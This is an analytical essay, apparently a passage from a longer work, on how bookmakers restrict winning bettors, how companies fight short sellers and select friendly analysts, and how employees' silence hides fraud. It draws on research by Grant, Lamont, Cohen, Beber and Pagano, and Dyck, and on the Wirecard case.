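Some bookmakers keep customers who win. Pinnacle, a large online company, promises in its "Winners Welcome" policy, "We do not limit, discriminate or close accounts of successful players". It gives commercial reasons. It aims for a high volume of bets from anyone, and it says "we need sharp players to help tighten our odds".

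*New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, by Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, compares companies of this kind with traditional bookmakers. It calls Pinnacle, SBOBet, 188Bet and IBCBet book-balancers because they keep moving their odds until they stand to lose little whoever wins. Ladbrokes, William Hill, Bet365 and Stan James are position-takers. They change their odds less often, accept that some results will cost them money, and restrict customers who seem to know too much.

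Two earlier papers, which Grant and colleagues build on, explain why a bookmaker would operate in the second way. In 2004 the economist Steven Levitt argued that bookmakers take large positions against their customers and set odds to exploit the customers' biases, such as a fondness for favourites, instead of simply matching bets on opposite sides and keeping the difference. In 2013 Egon Franck, Erwin Verbeek and Stephan Nüesch added that bookmakers also choose which customers to take those positions against. A bookmaker can therefore advertise odds that are too generous, as a shop might sell milk at a loss, and refuse customers who bet only at those odds. If this is right, some of the "errors" that skilled bettors find are deliberate, and a bookmaker learns nothing when someone points them out.

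Grant and colleagues retell an extreme example of a bookmaker choosing its customers, which the *Guardian* reported in 2016. A Bet365 customer deposited £30,000 and lost £23,000 of it on horse races, and the company emailed her the same day to say that it had raised her maximum bet. The next day she won £47,000 with what was left. Bet365 then limited her racing bets to £1, although two days of betting are very little evidence of whether someone is skilled. She could still bet as much as she liked on gaming products, where the company's margin is guaranteed.

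Grant and colleagues first measured how often the odds moved by checking one bookmaker from each group at nine points in the 24 hours before each of 2,132 matches in six European leagues. SBOBet's odds had changed since the previous check 77% of the time, compared with 12.4% for Ladbrokes. SBOBet will have made some of these changes to balance its book rather than to respond to news, so the frequency alone does not show that its odds were better.

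Grant and colleagues next looked for arbitrage, which means betting on every result with different bookmakers at odds that guarantee a profit. If one bookmaker offers 2.10 on a tennis player and another offers 2.05 on the opponent, a bettor who divides $100 correctly between them gets back about $103.70 whoever wins. They found arbitrage opportunities in 545 of the 2,132 matches, about a quarter, with an average profit of 1.4%. In 84% of those cases, the best odds on the favourite and on the outsider came from different kinds of bookmaker. Without the odds from one company, Stan James, the number of opportunities falls by nearly half. Franck and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in an earlier set of 12,782 matches. Arbitrage was possible in 0.8% of them among traditional bookmakers, and in 19.2% when they included Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against one another.

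When two bookmakers disagreed on a price, the one that restricts winners was usually wrong. In a simulation that gave less weight to long odds, bets placed with position-takers made about 4 cents per dollar, while bets placed with book-balancers lost 4.7 cents, close to what a random bet with them would lose. Position-takers could keep offering these prices because they would soon limit anyone who kept taking them.

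### How much accuracy they lose

The errors that create arbitrage are the worst ones. To measure overall accuracy, Grant and colleagues tested how well each bookmaker's odds, recorded within two hours of kick-off, predicted the results of 6,396 matches over three seasons. Their measure, a pseudo-R², is 0 if the odds are no better than a simple baseline and 1 if they predict every result with certainty.

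| Bookmaker | Policy towards winners | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ladbrokes | Restricts | 0.1085 |
| William Hill | Restricts | 0.1101 |
| Bet365 | Restricts | 0.1106 |
| SBOBet | Accepts | 0.1106 |
| 188Bet | Accepts | 0.1113 |
| Pinnacle | Accepts | 0.1114 |

The bookmakers that accept winners have slightly more accurate odds on average, as the dealer model would suggest. If the baseline gives a home win, a draw and an away win a one-in-three chance each, the gap between Pinnacle and Ladbrokes, the widest in the table, amounts to giving the actual result a probability of 50.16% instead of 50%. Bet365, which would take only £1 from the customer in the *Guardian*'s story, ties with SBOBet. Grant and colleagues think even such small differences are likely to matter economically, and they might for a professional betting on thousands of matches. The researchers do not report whether the gap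 is larger than chance would produce.

Copying is one plausible reason for the small gap. Pinnacle publishes its odds, so a rival can refuse every skilled customer and still learn what those customers think from Pinnacle's website. Grant and colleagues report correlations between the odds of seven bookmakers, all above 0.98. Bet365's odds are more accurate than Ladbrokes' and closer to those of the book-balancers. This fits copying, but the pattern would look much the same if Bet365 had better forecasters of its own.

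Grant and colleagues point out that the position-takers cannot be copying completely, because if they were, their odds would not leave room for arbitrage in a quarter of matches. They suggest that these companies may prefer to stand out on popular bets to attract customers, and may also be slow to follow when better-informed bookmakers change their prices. Both explanations could apply to the same company on different days.

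The timing of the test probably also makes the restrictive bookmakers look better than they are. By two hours before kick-off, the teams' injuries are mostly public and the more accurate prices have had days to settle. Kaunitz and colleagues' rule earned 9.9% on odds from earlier in the day and 3.5% on final odds, possibly because individual bookmakers stray further when there is less to copy, although the two simulations covered different years. The matches were also in major leagues, where many companies quote the same bet. On an obscure bet, such as how many points one basketball player will score, a bookmaker may have no well-informed rival to copy.

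So a bookmaker that turns winners away seems to lose little accuracy on a big football match, at least while rivals still accept them. It can copy those rivals' prices without paying the winners itself. If Pinnacle and the others also turned winners away, the winners' information would no longer reach the market, and both the original and the copied prices would get worse.

Exclusion does give up business. Grant and colleagues describe the position-takers, which shut out informed customers, as having lower turnover and higher margins than the book-balancers. The higher margins count against the argument, drawn from the dealer model, that shutting out informed customers lets competition bring prices down for everyone else. They do not prove that exclusion raises prices, because the position-takers differ in other ways: several run betting shops, and all of them carry the risk of an expensive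 result. But ordinary customers have little reason to think they are getting the savings, except perhaps through promotional odds.

### The operators' case

Bookmakers mainly argue that nobody has a right to bet with them. Rhodes accepts this, noting that British law doesn't require bookmakers to serve everyone, that companies may manage their liabilities as they see fit, and that discrimination law doesn't protect people for being good at betting. Wiggin's *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, a law firm's commentary, goes further, arguing that it is not unfair for a bookmaker to restrict customers without giving reasons if it has warned them that it might impose restrictions.

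Promotions give bookmakers a more specific justification for refusing some customers. Suppose a bookmaker offers a new customer a free $50 bet, and the customer uses it on an outsider at odds of 3.00, which would pay a profit of $100 if the outsider won. The customer then bets $69 on the favourite at 1.45 with another company, and makes about $31 whoever wins. This takes no knowledge of sport, and the bookmaker learns nothing about its odds. A company that could not refuse such customers would have to offer less to everyone.

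Pricing errors can be far more expensive. During the 2025 baseball playoffs, a DraftKings employee wrongly marked the player Nathan Lukes as not taking part, according to *Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited* (Dorson, 2025). The mistake let a customer combine several bets on Lukes's hits into parlays, single bets that pay only if every part wins. A parlay multiplies the odds of its parts, so the payout is far too generous when one part winning makes the others likely to win as well. The customer staked $12,950 on 27 parlays and was due $934,147.83. DraftKings asked permission to cancel the faulty parts, arguing that the customer had knowingly exploited the error and evaded its controls, and that paying out would be unfair to other customers. Pennsylvania's regulator agreed, but those of New Jersey and Massachusetts refused. Some of the Massachusetts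 commissioners thought DraftKings should have caught the mistake before it went live.

That is a fair answer to DraftKings, and it encourages companies to check their prices. It also makes limits more attractive, because a bookmaker that cannot cancel a bet after an error has more reason to restrict anyone who looks capable of finding the next error.

### Telling customers why

After its study of limits, the Massachusetts regulator considered making bookmakers review every lowered stake factor by hand twice a year and researching a cap on the share of customers a company may limit. It settled on a disclosure rule, which does not stop bookmakers from limiting anyone. Since 1 June 2026, bookmakers in the state have had to tell a customer about a limit within 48 hours, give a specific explanation, and name the kinds of bet it covers. Edelstein (2026) reports in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts,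 You’ll Now Know Why* that each further cut requires another notice and that the rule also covers limits imposed years ago. One company had proposed telling customers that a limit was "due to a business decision", which Commissioner Paul Brodeur called "kind of offensive".

The first notices named types of behaviour. Besides the letter about market inefficiency, DraftKings sent one to a customer it suspected of trying to profit from delays in updating odds during live games. Both letters contained the slip "indicative of indicative of", which Edelstein took as a sign that the company was filling in a template (*Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, 2026). Most of the Fanatics notices that Legal Sports Report saw cited behaviour that matched "a network of restricted users" and suggested arbitrage.

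A customer who gets such a letter learns roughly what the company suspects but not which bets prompted it, so the suspicion would be hard to contest. Still, the letters help to explain the British figures, because none of the reasons in them refers to winning. The companies were judging how people bet and, in Fanatics' case, partly whom they resembled, so a customer could fit every description and still be losing money. Bookmakers could also learn more from some of the suspected behaviour than from the rest. A bettor who finds a market inefficiency may know something about the sport, whereas one who sees a goal a few seconds before the odds change has only reacted quickly.

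*Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* (Mullan, 2026) reports that the regulator's staff allege Fanatics failed to notify 132 customers whom it limited between late July and early September 2026. The regulator had announced no penalty by early November.

Other countries restrict bookmakers' power to limit customers' bets. SBC News' *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions* says that bookmakers in France and Spain may not impose stake limits on individual customers. Racing authorities in some Australian states, including New South Wales and Victoria, require bookmakers to accept bets on horse races up to a set potential payout. Rules like these keep skilled customers in the market, but the dealer model suggests that other customers will bear some of the cost. A bookmaker that must accept informed bets can protect itself by raising its margin or lowering the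 maximum bet for everyone.

### Where restricted customers go

A customer whom one bookmaker restricts can try an exchange or, where it is legal, a company like Pinnacle. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, are a similar option. An exchange earns commission whoever wins, so it has less reason to exclude anybody. But its other customers bear the losses to skilled bettors, and they may leave if they lose too often. Betfair dealt with this by charging its most successful customers extra, and Grant and colleagues report that the charge could reach 60% of a bettor's profits. The charge is heavy, but the bettor can keep betting, and the exchange's odds still reflect what the bettor knows.

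It is unclear how many people have made the move, because the Massachusetts and British data do not show where customers bet next. Grant and colleagues predicted that traditional bookmakers would lose ground to the companies that accept winners and would begin to imitate them. Restrictions have not faded since then, at least in Britain. Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* reports that the share of surveyed bettors who had faced a restriction in the previous twelve months rose from 25.6% in 2023 to 31.9% in the latest survey, though different people may have chosen to answer each time.

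Rhodes is more worried that restrictions may push customers towards illegal bookmakers, or towards opening and borrowing several accounts so that no company can tell who is betting, though he treats both as open questions. Using several accounts would partly defeat the purpose of a restriction, because the bookmaker would still be taking skilled customers' bets under other people's names. Its records of who was good at what would also be wrong.

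## What happens to companies that fight short sellers and sceptical analysts?

A listed company's shares trade on a public exchange, so it can't turn away well-informed traders as a bookmaker can, but it can make things harder for people who bet against it. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. If the price has fallen by then, the short seller keeps the difference, less the cost of borrowing.

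Someone who sells a share short at $50 and buys it back at $20 makes nearly $30, so it can be worth spending months looking for fraud in a company's accounts. It can also be profitable to publish an exaggerated or false accusation, as long as the price stays down until the short seller has bought the shares back. But going public carries risks. *Short campaigns by hedge funds* (2026) points out that US law doesn't require short sellers to reveal their positions, and that people who had bet against GameStop, a video game retailer, faced threats of violence in early 2021.

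### Companies that fought back

Lamont (2012), in *Go Down Fighting*, searched newspapers, newswires and press releases for public disputes between US companies and short sellers, and found 327 at 266 companies between 1977 and 2002. In just over half, the company only made accusations or threats. In others, the company or its shareholders sued, or the company asked the authorities to investigate. In the rest, the company tried to obstruct short selling itself, most often by urging shareholders not to lend out their shares.

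That last tactic relies on a lender's right to demand the shares back at any time. A short seller who can't find another lender then has to buy shares at whatever the current price is. If enough shareholders withdraw their shares from lending, many short sellers have to buy at once, which can push the price up.

Solv-Ex claimed to have a way of extracting oil from tar-laden sand, and short sellers were calling it a fraud. In February 1996, the company wrote to shareholders suggesting that they ask their brokers for their share certificates, which would have stopped short sellers from borrowing those shares. The share price rose from about $25 to $35 in less than three weeks. Later that year, Solv-Ex hired private investigators and sued a well-known short seller. It went bankrupt in 1997, and in 2000 a court ruled that it had defrauded investors.

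Lamont measured how each company's shares performed against an index of the whole US market, starting the month after the dispute became public.

| What the company did | Events | Average monthly return relative to the market, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Accused or threatened short sellers | 175 | −2.28% |
| Sued them or sought an investigation | 101 | −2.24% |
| Obstructed borrowing or trading of its shares | 51 | −2.66% |
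| All events | 327 | −2.34% |

A shortfall of 2.34% a month compounds to about 25% over a year. Over three years, the companies trailed the market by an average of 1.48% a month, which compounds to about 42%.

The market index is a crude comparison, because most of these companies had high share prices relative to their assets, and such companies tend to have lower returns anyway. Lamont therefore also compared each one with a group of companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance. The average shortfall was then 1.88% a month, or 1.23%, with weaker statistical support, when larger companies were given more weight. Returns also varied a lot, and about 41% of the individual monthly returns matched or beat the market.

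### Does fighting do the damage?

Lamont's explanation is that fights keep pessimists out of the market, so the share price stays too high and then slowly falls. A model by Harrison and Kreps, which Lamont uses as an illustration, shows that when pessimists are kept out, the price can even exceed what the optimists think the share is worth.

Suppose two groups of investors agree that a share will eventually be worth either $300 or $100, with equal probability, so both value it at $200. Group A believes that news due before then will settle which value is right, and group B believes the news will be meaningless. A will pay $300 if the news is good, and B will still pay $200 if it is bad. Either group can therefore expect to sell the share for an average of $250 after the news, and will pay up to $250 for it today. Short sellers would normally profit from this $50 gap and close it, but they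 can't if the company has made its shares impossible to borrow.

On this account, poor returns after a fight suggest that the fight kept the share price inflated for a while. The company may have gained from this, for example by issuing new shares at the inflated price, while investors who bought before the price fell lost money.

But the same returns could appear if fighting had no effect. Suppose short sellers accuse 100 companies and half the accusations are true. When the facts come out, the guilty companies' shares fall by 40% and the others' don't move. If 30 of the 50 guilty companies fight but only 10 of the 50 innocent ones do, the companies that fought lose 30% on average and those that kept quiet lose about 13%. The difference arises entirely because guilty companies were more likely to fight.

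Lamont replies that this possibility can't explain why the decline took so long. If a lawsuit merely revealed that a company was overvalued, investors should have marked its shares down at once, but the companies kept trailing the market for up to three years. Something must have kept pessimists from correcting the price sooner. Some direct evidence indicates that these shares were hard to short. Of 36 companies whose first fight fell between April 1999 and September 2001, six were on another researcher's list of the US shares that were most expensive to borrow, which included only about 0.5% of all US shares.

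That is decent evidence that obstacles to short selling kept prices too high. It is much weaker evidence that the companies created those obstacles, because shares also become expensive to borrow when many people want to short them. Short sellers were already increasing their bets in the months before the typical fight. The increase stopped about two months afterwards, but Lamont can't tell whether it would have stopped anyway.

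The table gives another reason for doubt. An accusation doesn't prevent anyone from borrowing shares, yet companies that only made accusations did about as badly as those that sued or obstructed short sellers, and the differences were not statistically significant. Lamont suggests that some companies in the first row also took steps that no newspaper reported. That may be right, but one would also expect similar losses if fighting were mainly a symptom. The attempts to force short sellers out also had little visible effect. In 24 cases with a clear date, the shares beat the market by 4.6% in the days around the company's appeal to shareholders, which is too little to rule out chance with so few cases.

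Lamont's comparison groups matched companies by size, valuation and past returns, but not by how heavily short sellers had bet against them. A better test would compare companies that short sellers had attacked equally hard, some of which fought back while others kept quiet. Even that test would have trouble with companies that knew they were guilty when nobody else did. Lamont's results are a good reason not to own shares in a company that is fighting short sellers, but they do not establish that the fight made the company worse.

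### Choosing who asks the questions

Companies can also deal with sceptics more quietly, by choosing who gets to question their managers. After publishing their quarterly results, most large companies hold a conference call at which analysts, who rate shares for investors, can ask the managers questions. The managers' team can see on a screen who is listening and who wants to ask a question, and privately tells the operator whom to put through.

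In *Casting Conference Calls*, Cohen, Lou and Malloy (2020) matched transcripts of 83,685 US conference calls from 2003 to 2015 with the ratings that analysts had given the company over the previous year, on a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy). On average, about ten analysts covered a company, and each had a 38% chance of getting to ask a question. The chance was about 6 percentage points higher for an analyst whose rating was one point higher, such as "buy" instead of "hold".

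Cohen and colleagues measured how much more favourably, on average, the analysts who spoke on each call rated the company than the analysts who didn't. They treat a large gap as a sign that the company was "casting" the call by choosing friendly analysts to speak. The gap exceeded 0.6 points for 17% to 22% of companies in a typical quarter, and they use that share as an estimate of how common casting is. The estimate is probably far too high, because if only four of ten analysts speak, choosing them at random would produce a gap that large in roughly one call in six. In about 40% of calls, the speakers were no more favourable than the analysts who stayed silent.

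But large gaps did predict trouble. When a company's gap was one standard deviation (about 0.6 points) larger than another's, its shares returned about 0.16 percentage points less around its next results. It was also 32% more likely to restate its earnings in the following quarter, which would raise the chance from about 2% to 2.6%. These differences are small for any one company, but an investor who bought the fifth of companies with the lowest gaps and shorted the fifth with the highest, only for the few days around their next results, would have earned between 1.3% and 1.5% a month before trading costs.

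Casting can't have caused the bad results, which were mostly already coming. Cohen and colleagues argue that managers cast calls to delay bad news, and the timing supports this. Gaps were larger at companies that had only just met analysts' earnings forecasts, were about to issue new shares, or had insiders who were about to sell. Share prices also did slightly better around the calls with larger gaps. If managers did keep the price higher for three months, the people who bought shares from them in that time paid too much.

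The main rival explanation is that the sceptics didn't want to speak. Cohen and colleagues asked companies and the largest call provider for the lists of people waiting to ask questions, but were refused. They looked instead at the 25% to 30% of calls that ended with a statement that there were no more questions. On those calls the company had presumably turned nobody away, and a large gap predicted neither poor returns nor restatements. The test isn't conclusive, because managers with nothing to hide may also be more willing to stay until the questions run out.

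Companies also seem to call less often on analysts who have asked negative questions. Analysts whose questions had twice the ratio of negative to positive words were about 6% less likely to be called on again. The paper also describes Colin Gillis, an analyst who was pessimistic about Amazon's prospects and said the company had refused to give him the number for its April 2013 call. Amazon's next results missed analysts' forecasts, which Cohen and colleagues treat as consistent with their findings, but one disappointing quarter doesn't show that Gillis was right about the company.

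Each additional quarter of casting in a year was associated with a loss of about 0.12 analysts the following year, mostly analysts who hadn't spoken. In Hirschman's terms, the company had turned voice into exit. It also lost some of the attention that makes its shares easier to trade.

### When a regulator shuts out every short seller

During the financial crisis, many governments banned short selling. These bans help separate the effects of restricting short sellers from the problems that lead companies to fight them, because no individual company chose the bans. Within a country, the same rule usually applied to sound banks and banks with something to hide.

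In *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, Beber and Pagano (2013) followed 16,491 shares in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Some countries banned short selling of all shares, some banned it only for financial companies' shares, and some had no ban. The bans also had different dates, so Beber and Pagano could compare shares under a ban with others going through the same crisis.

The bans made shares more expensive to trade. In the US, the typical spread between buying and selling prices more than tripled for shares under the ban, while it rose by about half for the rest. Across the 12 countries that banned short selling only for financial companies, Beber and Pagano found that a full ban was associated with a spread 0.46 percentage points wider, after controlling for permanent differences between shares and daily market-wide changes. The estimate roughly doubled when they paired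 each banned share with a similar one outside the ban. Both estimates are substantial, since the median spread in their whole sample was 1.24%.

In the simple dealer model, by contrast, shutting out informed customers narrows the spread. Beber and Pagano describe effects that the model leaves out. Dealers sell short to manage the shares they hold, other traders can no longer compete with them, and slower news leaves everyone less sure what a share is worth.

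Prices also adjusted more slowly to news, especially bad news, during short-selling bans. If a price reflects news at once, its movement one week should do little to predict its movement the next. After removing market-wide movements, Beber and Pagano found a stronger link between one week's movement and the next when a ban was in force. In a related test, the price behaved like a random walk, in which past movements don't help to predict future ones, for 53% of shares outside a ban but only 39% of those under one.

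Regulators had hoped the bans would support prices, but Beber and Pagano found no sign that they did, except possibly in the US. The US ban coincided with news of a bank bailout, so it is hard to say which helped. Christopher Cox, who had introduced the US ban as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said at the end of 2008 that its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits.

Regulators chose to impose the bans when banks were in trouble and trading was already drying up. Beber and Pagano tried to correct for this timing by predicting each ban from earlier signs of stress in a country's financial system, such as the price of insurance against banks defaulting. The spread still widened, by 0.31 percentage points. The method assumes that last period's fear about banks affects today's spread only by making a ban more likely, which is debatable in a panic. Even so, this is much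 better evidence of cause and effect than anything in Lamont's data. But it is evidence about how banning short sales affects the market, not about what happens to a company that sues a critic.

Beber and Pagano also studied rules that made short sellers disclose their positions. These rules were associated with narrower bid-ask spreads, perhaps because people trade less aggressively on private information when others can see their positions. A regulator worried about manipulation may therefore do better to require disclosure than to ban short selling.

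### When the short seller is wrong

Companies that fight short sellers usually say they are the victims of lies, and some of them are. Ogorodniks and Sirbu (2020) studied 940 public campaigns by short sellers against US companies from 2010 to 2017. In 12% of them, the share price fell sharply after the announcement and then recovered, as one would expect if someone had spread a false story to make a quick profit. On average, however, the short sellers were well informed and bet against shares that were overpriced.

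The 12% is a rough guide. A price can recover because an honest short seller made a mistake, or because the company pushed it back up. A false accusation might also do lasting damage, for instance by frightening off lenders, so that the price never recovers and the campaign looks accurate. *Short campaigns by hedge funds* found no evidence that the funds' public statements were manipulative. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because hedge funds may have more of a reputation to protect than the anonymous writers of some short reports. Ogorodniks and Sirbu found that prices react more strongly to short sellers with better reputations, but that investors can't reliably tell informed short sellers from manipulators at first.

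Liu, Low and Putnins argue in a 2023 article on Columbia Law School's blog that public campaigns harm product innovation at the companies they target. If they are right, even an accurate campaign may harm people other than shareholders.

Lamont thinks short sellers usually turn out to be right in public battles with companies, though his paper gives examples rather than a count. In 1989 the US Congress held hearings on alleged abuses by short sellers, and officials from three companies testified. Prosecutors later charged the presidents of two of those companies with fraud, and the SEC found that the third had made false and misleading statements. In April 2008 Richard Fuld, chief executive of the bank Lehman Brothers, said of short sellers, "I will hurt the shorts, and that is my goal." Lehman collapsed that September. Cases like these are memorable because the companies failed, so we can't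 use them to estimate how often short sellers are wrong.

Most companies attacked by short sellers don't sue them. Hedge Fund Alpha, an investment publication, reports on research by Brendel and Ryans in which 6% of short sellers' attacks led to a lawsuit or a threat of one. Of the companies that sued, half later left the stock exchange. That figure is hard to interpret without the one for companies that didn't sue, and companies also leave exchanges for harmless reasons such as a takeover. Three lawyers at the firm Skadden advise companies that suing short sellers is not an effective response, but Mitts (2023) disagrees in *Why Short Attacks May Compel a Company to Sue*.

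If an innocent company says nothing, investors may take its silence as an admission, but if it sues, it is doing what many guilty companies do. It can instead let someone independent examine its books. In Brendel and Ryans' data, 4% of companies had outside lawyers investigate. An independent investigation is a stronger signal of innocence than a lawsuit, as long as the investigators can see everything and the company has to publish what they find.

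### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German company that processed electronic payments, had critics for five years before it collapsed. The dates below come from *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), in which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) examined how German authorities had supervised the company's accounts.

The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounting in April 2015. In February 2016 a group called Zatarra published a report accusing the company of fraud and money laundering. The following month BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, began investigating people who had held short positions at the time for suspected market manipulation. A separate body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, was already checking Wirecard's 2014 accounts. It also received allegations from a whistleblower, but in December 2016 it found no indication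 of incorrect accounting. In September 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, Germany's main share index.

On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported suspicions of forged contracts at Wirecard's business in Singapore. Two days later BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, opened another inquiry into market manipulation. On 15 February it asked Germany's accounting enforcement panel to examine Wirecard's latest half-year accounts. On 18 February it banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months, with a favourable opinion from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. On 10 April BaFin filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors in Munich against traders and two journalists on suspicion of market manipulation.

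Two weeks later the *Financial Times* published evidence that three obscure partner companies had supplied almost all of Wirecard's profit in 2016. The next day, Wirecard released its 2018 accounts with a clean opinion from its auditor, EY. After further reports in October, it hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that Wirecard had been unable to produce bank statements for an account that supposedly held €1 billion.

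At the end of 2018 Wirecard claimed to hold €2.7 billion in cash. On 16 June 2020 EY told the company that, according to the banks concerned, documents confirming €1.9 billion in trust accounts were forgeries. Wirecard admitted on 22 June that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency on 25 June.

It is hard to say how much blame the ban deserves. BaFin had reason to look at the short sellers, who stood to gain from bad news about Wirecard whether or not it was true. It also asked for a check of the accounts three days before it imposed the ban. The ban lasted only two months, existing shareholders could still sell, and the *Financial Times* went on publishing. Nobody can say how much sooner Wirecard would have collapsed without the ban.

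The authorities' slow work on the accounts probably mattered more. ESMA found that the panel should have taken media allegations more seriously between 2015 and 2018, and looked more thoroughly into those it received while examining the 2014 accounts. BaFin's accounts team sometimes didn't know about important articles, even when Wirecard's share price had dropped sharply after them. The panel and BaFin also disagreed about which of them was supposed to deal with fraud. But the ban and the criminal complaint can't have helped, because they showed investors that the regulator suspected the critics, sixteen months before the company admitted that the money was missing.

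Moechel (2026), in *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, puts the damage at about €24 billion. That total probably includes share values that were never real, but people who bought shares in Wirecard's last few years paid real money, some of it to earlier shareholders who sold in time. About 50,000 shareholders will probably recover nothing, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

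Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, says that Jan Marsalek, a fellow manager now on the run, deceived him. In September 2026, the judges trying Braun called his claim to be a victim baseless, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that they are due to give their verdict on him and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027.

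## What do organisations lose when employees stay silent?

A short seller may spend months looking for a fraud that some of the company's own staff already know about. Employees come across errors in the course of their work, with little or no extra effort, so they are often an organisation's best-informed critics. But they can lose a great deal by speaking up, because the organisation pays their wages.

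### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to establish who first exposed each large corporate fraud in the US between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that courts had dismissed, suits that companies had settled for less than $3 million, and a few other types. The remaining 216 cases are alleged frauds, because companies that settle almost never admit wrongdoing. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to find who had set off the exposure, which was not always the person the press later credited. For example, they trace the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as its whistleblower.

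In 64 cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers exposed 14.5%, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%. Employees led short sellers by only a few cases. But the count may understate the role of employees, since they may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and short sellers credited with exposing a problem.

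Even so, 17% is low for people with such good information. Dyck and colleagues point out that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. So in most of these cases, someone inside probably knew and said nothing in public, and investors had to wait for an outsider to work it out.

What happened to those who spoke helps explain why. Judging by the paper's percentages, 17 of the 27 employee whistleblowers gave their names. Fourteen of those 17 (82%) lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. Seventeen people are too few for a precise rate, the evidence comes partly from the whistleblowers themselves, and companies caught in a fraud often cut staff anyway. The figures for auditors allow a better comparison. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those whose clients' frauds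 came to light in some other way.

These figures may understate the risk, because they cover only people who chose to speak, and those who expected to suffer most presumably kept quiet. NYU's *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* describes a follow-up with a larger sample, in which rank-and-file employees bore most of the financial cost, while middle and senior managers did not appear to lose much. Money can also encourage employees to speak. In health care, where whistleblowers can more often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds.

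### When few complaints are a bad sign

Most employees who report a problem tell their employer and not the press, so outsiders rarely see what happens next. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines records of nearly two million internal reports made to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for other companies. They included the type of problem reported and how managers dealt with it, but not the text of the reports. More than half of the reports (54.9%) were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1% were about workplace safety, and only 0.7% were about accounting, although US law requires these systems specifically for accounting concerns.

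Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and paid less in government fines. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier draft. A company whose reporting system was one standard deviation more active than another's had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year, and its settlements were 8.9% smaller. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. More internal reports were not associated with more reports to regulators, so there was no sign that the systems encouraged staff to complain outside the company.

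Stubben and Welch suggest that every company has problems and that the number of reports mainly shows how many of them managers hear about. This could explain why companies with more reports face fewer lawsuits. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 10 of them, while another has 40 and its staff report 20. The first company has 90 unreported problems and the second has 20, yet a manager who compared only the number of reports would think the second was in worse shape.

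Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many leadership teams had set a "goal" of receiving no whistleblower reports, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling its staff that the reporting system exists. According to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*, companies with weak controls or signs of manipulated accounts tended to use their systems less. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it has an interest in the idea that complaints are healthy, but one would expect these patterns if the companies with the most to hide received the fewest reports.

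The study cannot show that reports prevent lawsuits. Companies with busier reporting systems were also older and more profitable, and good managers might both encourage complaints and avoid legal trouble for other reasons. Stubben and Welch control for the differences they can measure, but nobody has a good measure of how decent a company's managers are. But companies with more problems should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide any benefit from reporting. The two distortions work in opposite directions, and the data can't show which is larger. A better test would be to find companies that had to change their reporting systems for an unrelated reason and see whether lawsuits fell afterwards.

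Stubben and Welch also mention that managers might not want reports because a reporting system leaves a digital record that a court could demand. For the same reason, the firm in the earlier example would pay up to $10 million to avoid a written warning. The lawsuit figures suggest that this fear is exaggerated for a typical complaint, which concerns harassment or discrimination and usually costs less to deal with early. They are much weaker evidence about the rare report of a design flaw that would cost tens of millions of dollars to repair.

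### How silence spreads

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the title phrase to mean the widespread withholding of information about problems by employees. They argue that staff come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both, and that they can believe this without anyone having threatened them. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the article, gives the example of an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude that the dissent was the reason. The story spreads through gossip, and before long many people believe that the company punishes critics.

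One critic's setback can sharply raise the risk that other employees see in speaking up. Suppose employees think there is a 10% chance that their managers are vindictive. Vindictive managers would punish half of all critics, while under fair managers 5% of critics would suffer a setback by coincidence. If one critic then misses a promotion, Bayes's rule raises the employees' estimate that the managers are vindictive from 10% to 53%. The next critic's estimated risk of a setback triples, from about 10% to 29%, even though the managers may have done nothing wrong.

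Four more critics in a row would have to speak up unharmed to bring the estimate back below 10%. But if the first case frightens everyone into silence, no one else will speak up, and the belief will persist whether or not it is true. The dealer who turned away every informed customer had the same problem, because the people whose behaviour would have corrected the mistake were gone.

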